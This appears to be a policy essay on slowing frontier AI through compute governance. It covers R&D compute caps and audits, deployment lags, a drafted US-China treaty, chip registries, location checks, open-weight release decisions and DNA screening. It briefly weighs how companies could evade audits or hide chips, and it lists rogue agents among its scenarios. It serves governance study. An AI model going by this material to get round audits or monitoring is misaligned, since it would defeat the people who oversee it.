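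A simple calculation gives a similar delay. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, so a 15% cap would mean a cut of between 3.3-fold (from 50%) and 4.4-fold (from 66%). By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year in natural logarithms, or about 3.7-fold:

ln(3.3) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.9 years

ln(4.4) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.1 years

The cap would set research computing back by about a year but achieve little more. Fifteen percent of a growing total also grows, so after a year the researchers would have as much computing as they had before the cap, and progress would then continue at much the old pace. A longer delay would require a cap that tightens over time or a limit on total computing.

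The audit is the least certain part. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to mislead the auditor. If this means six percentage points, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%. By the calculation above, the cap would still delay that company by eight to eleven months, so it could work even with a fairly imprecise audit. Deciding what counts as capability research may be the bigger problem, because Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition, and a company under a cap would have every reason to prefer a narrow one.

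Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI needs audits of how companies use their chips, including plans that do not mention computing. An auditor has to establish that the chips it knows about are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no others. Otherwise, a company could agree to any restriction and ignore it on chips the auditor never sees. Lifland also warns against delaying only large training runs, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime and progress could jump once the authorities approved a run. This is a good reason to limit research computing as a whole, which compute thresholds do not do.

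The main alternative to a cap on AI R&D compute is a deployment lag, which would let a company use only models that are at least a set number of months old for its own AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

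The first test of both rules may come in California, where SB 27, a bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would impose them from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

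Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means or how to enforce it. The AI Futures Project's proposals address some of this, since an auditor can measure a percentage of chip-hours. The objection that China would catch up is harder to answer. Lifland and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer American discoveries to steal. Distillation makes this plausible. But the proposed delay is about a year, and the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only six or seven months behind, so a cap that applied only in the US could erase the American lead unless Chinese progress slowed considerably.

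### An agreement between states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement that would bind the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text. The agreement's purpose is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task until researchers know how to do it safely. The two countries would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions.

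| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must register it and keep it at a monitored site |
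| Running existing models | Permission to continue, with monitoring of registered clusters |

The limits are consistent with each other because a cluster small enough to avoid registration could train very little. Sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The draft would not regulate clusters of sixteen H100s, which can serve somewhere between 30 and 500 copies of a trillion-parameter model. In larger clusters, inspectors would check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. One option is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training.

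Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether the inference itself is dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and largely omit them because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But AI agents now write the code and run many of the experiments at leading laboratories, so an agreement signed today would also need to restrict what existing models may do in AI research. As a blunt fallback, their draft agreement requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot establish how the chips are being used.

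The draft also cannot withdraw models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and some had published the parameters. The draft's ban on large-scale further training is meant to stop anyone from making these models much more capable, but it would not cover small adaptations, such as the distillation described earlier (roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP).

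Better algorithms would steadily weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. To keep pace, the size of an unregistered cluster would have to fall just as quickly, and it would be down to a single H100 in two and a half years:

ln(16) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could receive asylum and money. But discoveries made outside those companies would matter too, and by the same paper's estimate about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

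AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is convincing for big training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but much less so for harmful uses of a model, which can look like any other work.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government currently wants such an agreement. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle in the United States, where 64% of adults in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast, as josefely (2026) reports in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*. But people who want AI to slow down may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

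### Registering chips outside large data centres

The agreement depends on finding the chips, and small groups of them are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult for sites with fewer than 100.

A registry would reduce the need to search. Owners of a cluster above the limit would report its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. New chips would be easier to register, because almost all come from a few factories that inspectors could watch. Existing chips would take longer, because officials would have to use sales records to work out who bought them.

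Location checks would show whether a registered chip is still where its owner reported it. The usual proposal is to time the chip's reply to a server at a known place. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometres away. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, to show that no other chip sent it. This is a strong way to detect smuggling to another country, but it does not show what the chip is doing.

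Controls built into chips could do more, such as switch off a chip whose licence has expired. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure enough to withstand attacks by a skilled government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones could be ready in months. They think engineers could fit the controls to existing chips in another one or two years, if the authorities already knew where the chips were.

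The burden on individuals would be slight at first, because few people own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Universities, hospitals and banks would bear more of it. They might have to move small clusters into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, and inspectors could come across patients' records or trade secrets. The authorities would also have a list of everyone with serious computing power and, if the hardware had built-in controls, could switch those computers off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power far more, an argument that will persuade only those who think superintelligence could arrive soon.

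A registry based on arithmetic speed would also miss machines such as the Mac Studio, which have enough memory to run very large models. Counting memory as well, a remedy that Rahman's simulation tested for training, would cover more of these machines, but it would also cover more people who only use them to edit films. Extending the registry to gaming cards would affect millions of households. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers would work and say it would be morally undesirable even if it did.

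### Safeguards when one copy is enough

None of these controls prevents a person with a downloaded model from asking it one dangerous question. Safeguards against this kind of harm have to apply before the developer publishes the model or at a later step that does not involve computing.

Once a developer decides to publish a model's parameters, nobody can recall them or stop users from removing the model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own work. Licences are a weak protection. For example, Chinese military researchers reportedly used Meta's models although Meta's terms forbade it.

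Özcan and colleagues propose that developers test each model to decide how openly to release it, publishing models that pose little risk and restricting access to dangerous ones. The main difficulty is that developers have no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Careful developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but only until another developer publishes a model that has it.

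The case for publishing most models is strong. Besides the benefit to safety research that Greenblatt pointed out, users of an open model can keep confidential data on their own machines, and no company or government can cut off their access, as happened to customers of Claude Fable. Open models also make countries without a leading AI company less dependent on countries that have one. Özcan and colleagues expect economic benefits too, citing nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies. They admit that the estimate is for ordinary software and that there is little direct evidence for AI. By mid-2025 they knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, though models were much weaker then.

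Thousands of models provide these benefits, but most of the danger comes from the few with serious ability in biology or hacking. A developer could delay publishing those few for some months and lose only a small part of the benefit. The delay helps only if others use it to prepare, by repairing software or improving the screening of DNA orders.

**Filtering training data.** A developer can leave documents about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, so the model never learns their contents. This suits open models because there is no separate safeguard for a user to remove. It should work particularly well for small models, which store fewer facts. It is less effective for a model that can search the scientific literature. It would do little about hacking, since finding flaws in programs takes largely the same knowledge as writing programs.

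**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works equally well whether the customer got advice from a frontier model, a small model or a textbook. Its effectiveness depends on how many suppliers take part and whether it recognises new variants as well as known sequences. An attacker who needs synthetic DNA has to buy it or make it, and making it takes more of the laboratory skill that most novices in the 2025 trial lacked.

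**Repairing software.** Repairing a flaw protects against every attacker, whatever hardware they have, and software companies can do the most if they get a new model before the public does. Installing the repair is often the slow part, and GLM-5.3 could exploit that delay in Firefox. Faster updates may therefore protect people more than finding additional flaws.

### Which controls reach which scenarios

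Controls on computing work best when a harm requires thousands of chips and someone other than the person causing it can refuse to supply them. When the owner of the chips is causing the harm, an auditor, a court or another government has to restrain the owner. If one copy of a model is enough to cause the harm, the most important controls are on the model before release and on the materials, software or institutions an attacker would need to reach afterwards.

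| Scenario | Controls on computing that reach it | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research | A cap on research computing, with audits; inspections under a treaty | A delay before a company uses a new model in its own research |
| A large AI workforce on rented or foreign chips | Customer checks, export licences, a chip registry | Protection of parameters against theft |
| A large AI workforce on the owner's chips | Audited disclosure for companies; inspections under a treaty for states | Courts and legislatures |
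| Mass surveillance | Export controls, for small states without a chip industry | Laws on collecting and searching data; refusal by AI suppliers |
| Gradual replacement of people | Limits on electric power | Political decisions about which jobs to give to AI |
| Biological advice | Compute thresholds that lead to tests before release | Filters on commercial services, decisions on releasing parameters, data filtering, DNA screening |
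| Specialised biology models | Almost none | Data filtering, DNA screening |
| Cyberattack | Compute thresholds that lead to tests; customer checks for very large attacks | Early access for defenders, fast repairs |
| Rogue agents | Customer checks and registries, which slow growth after the first copies | Security and monitoring at the developer |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Arms treaties, limits on military exports |
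| Fraud and propaganda | None | Banks, courts, and independent confirmation of urgent orders and reports |
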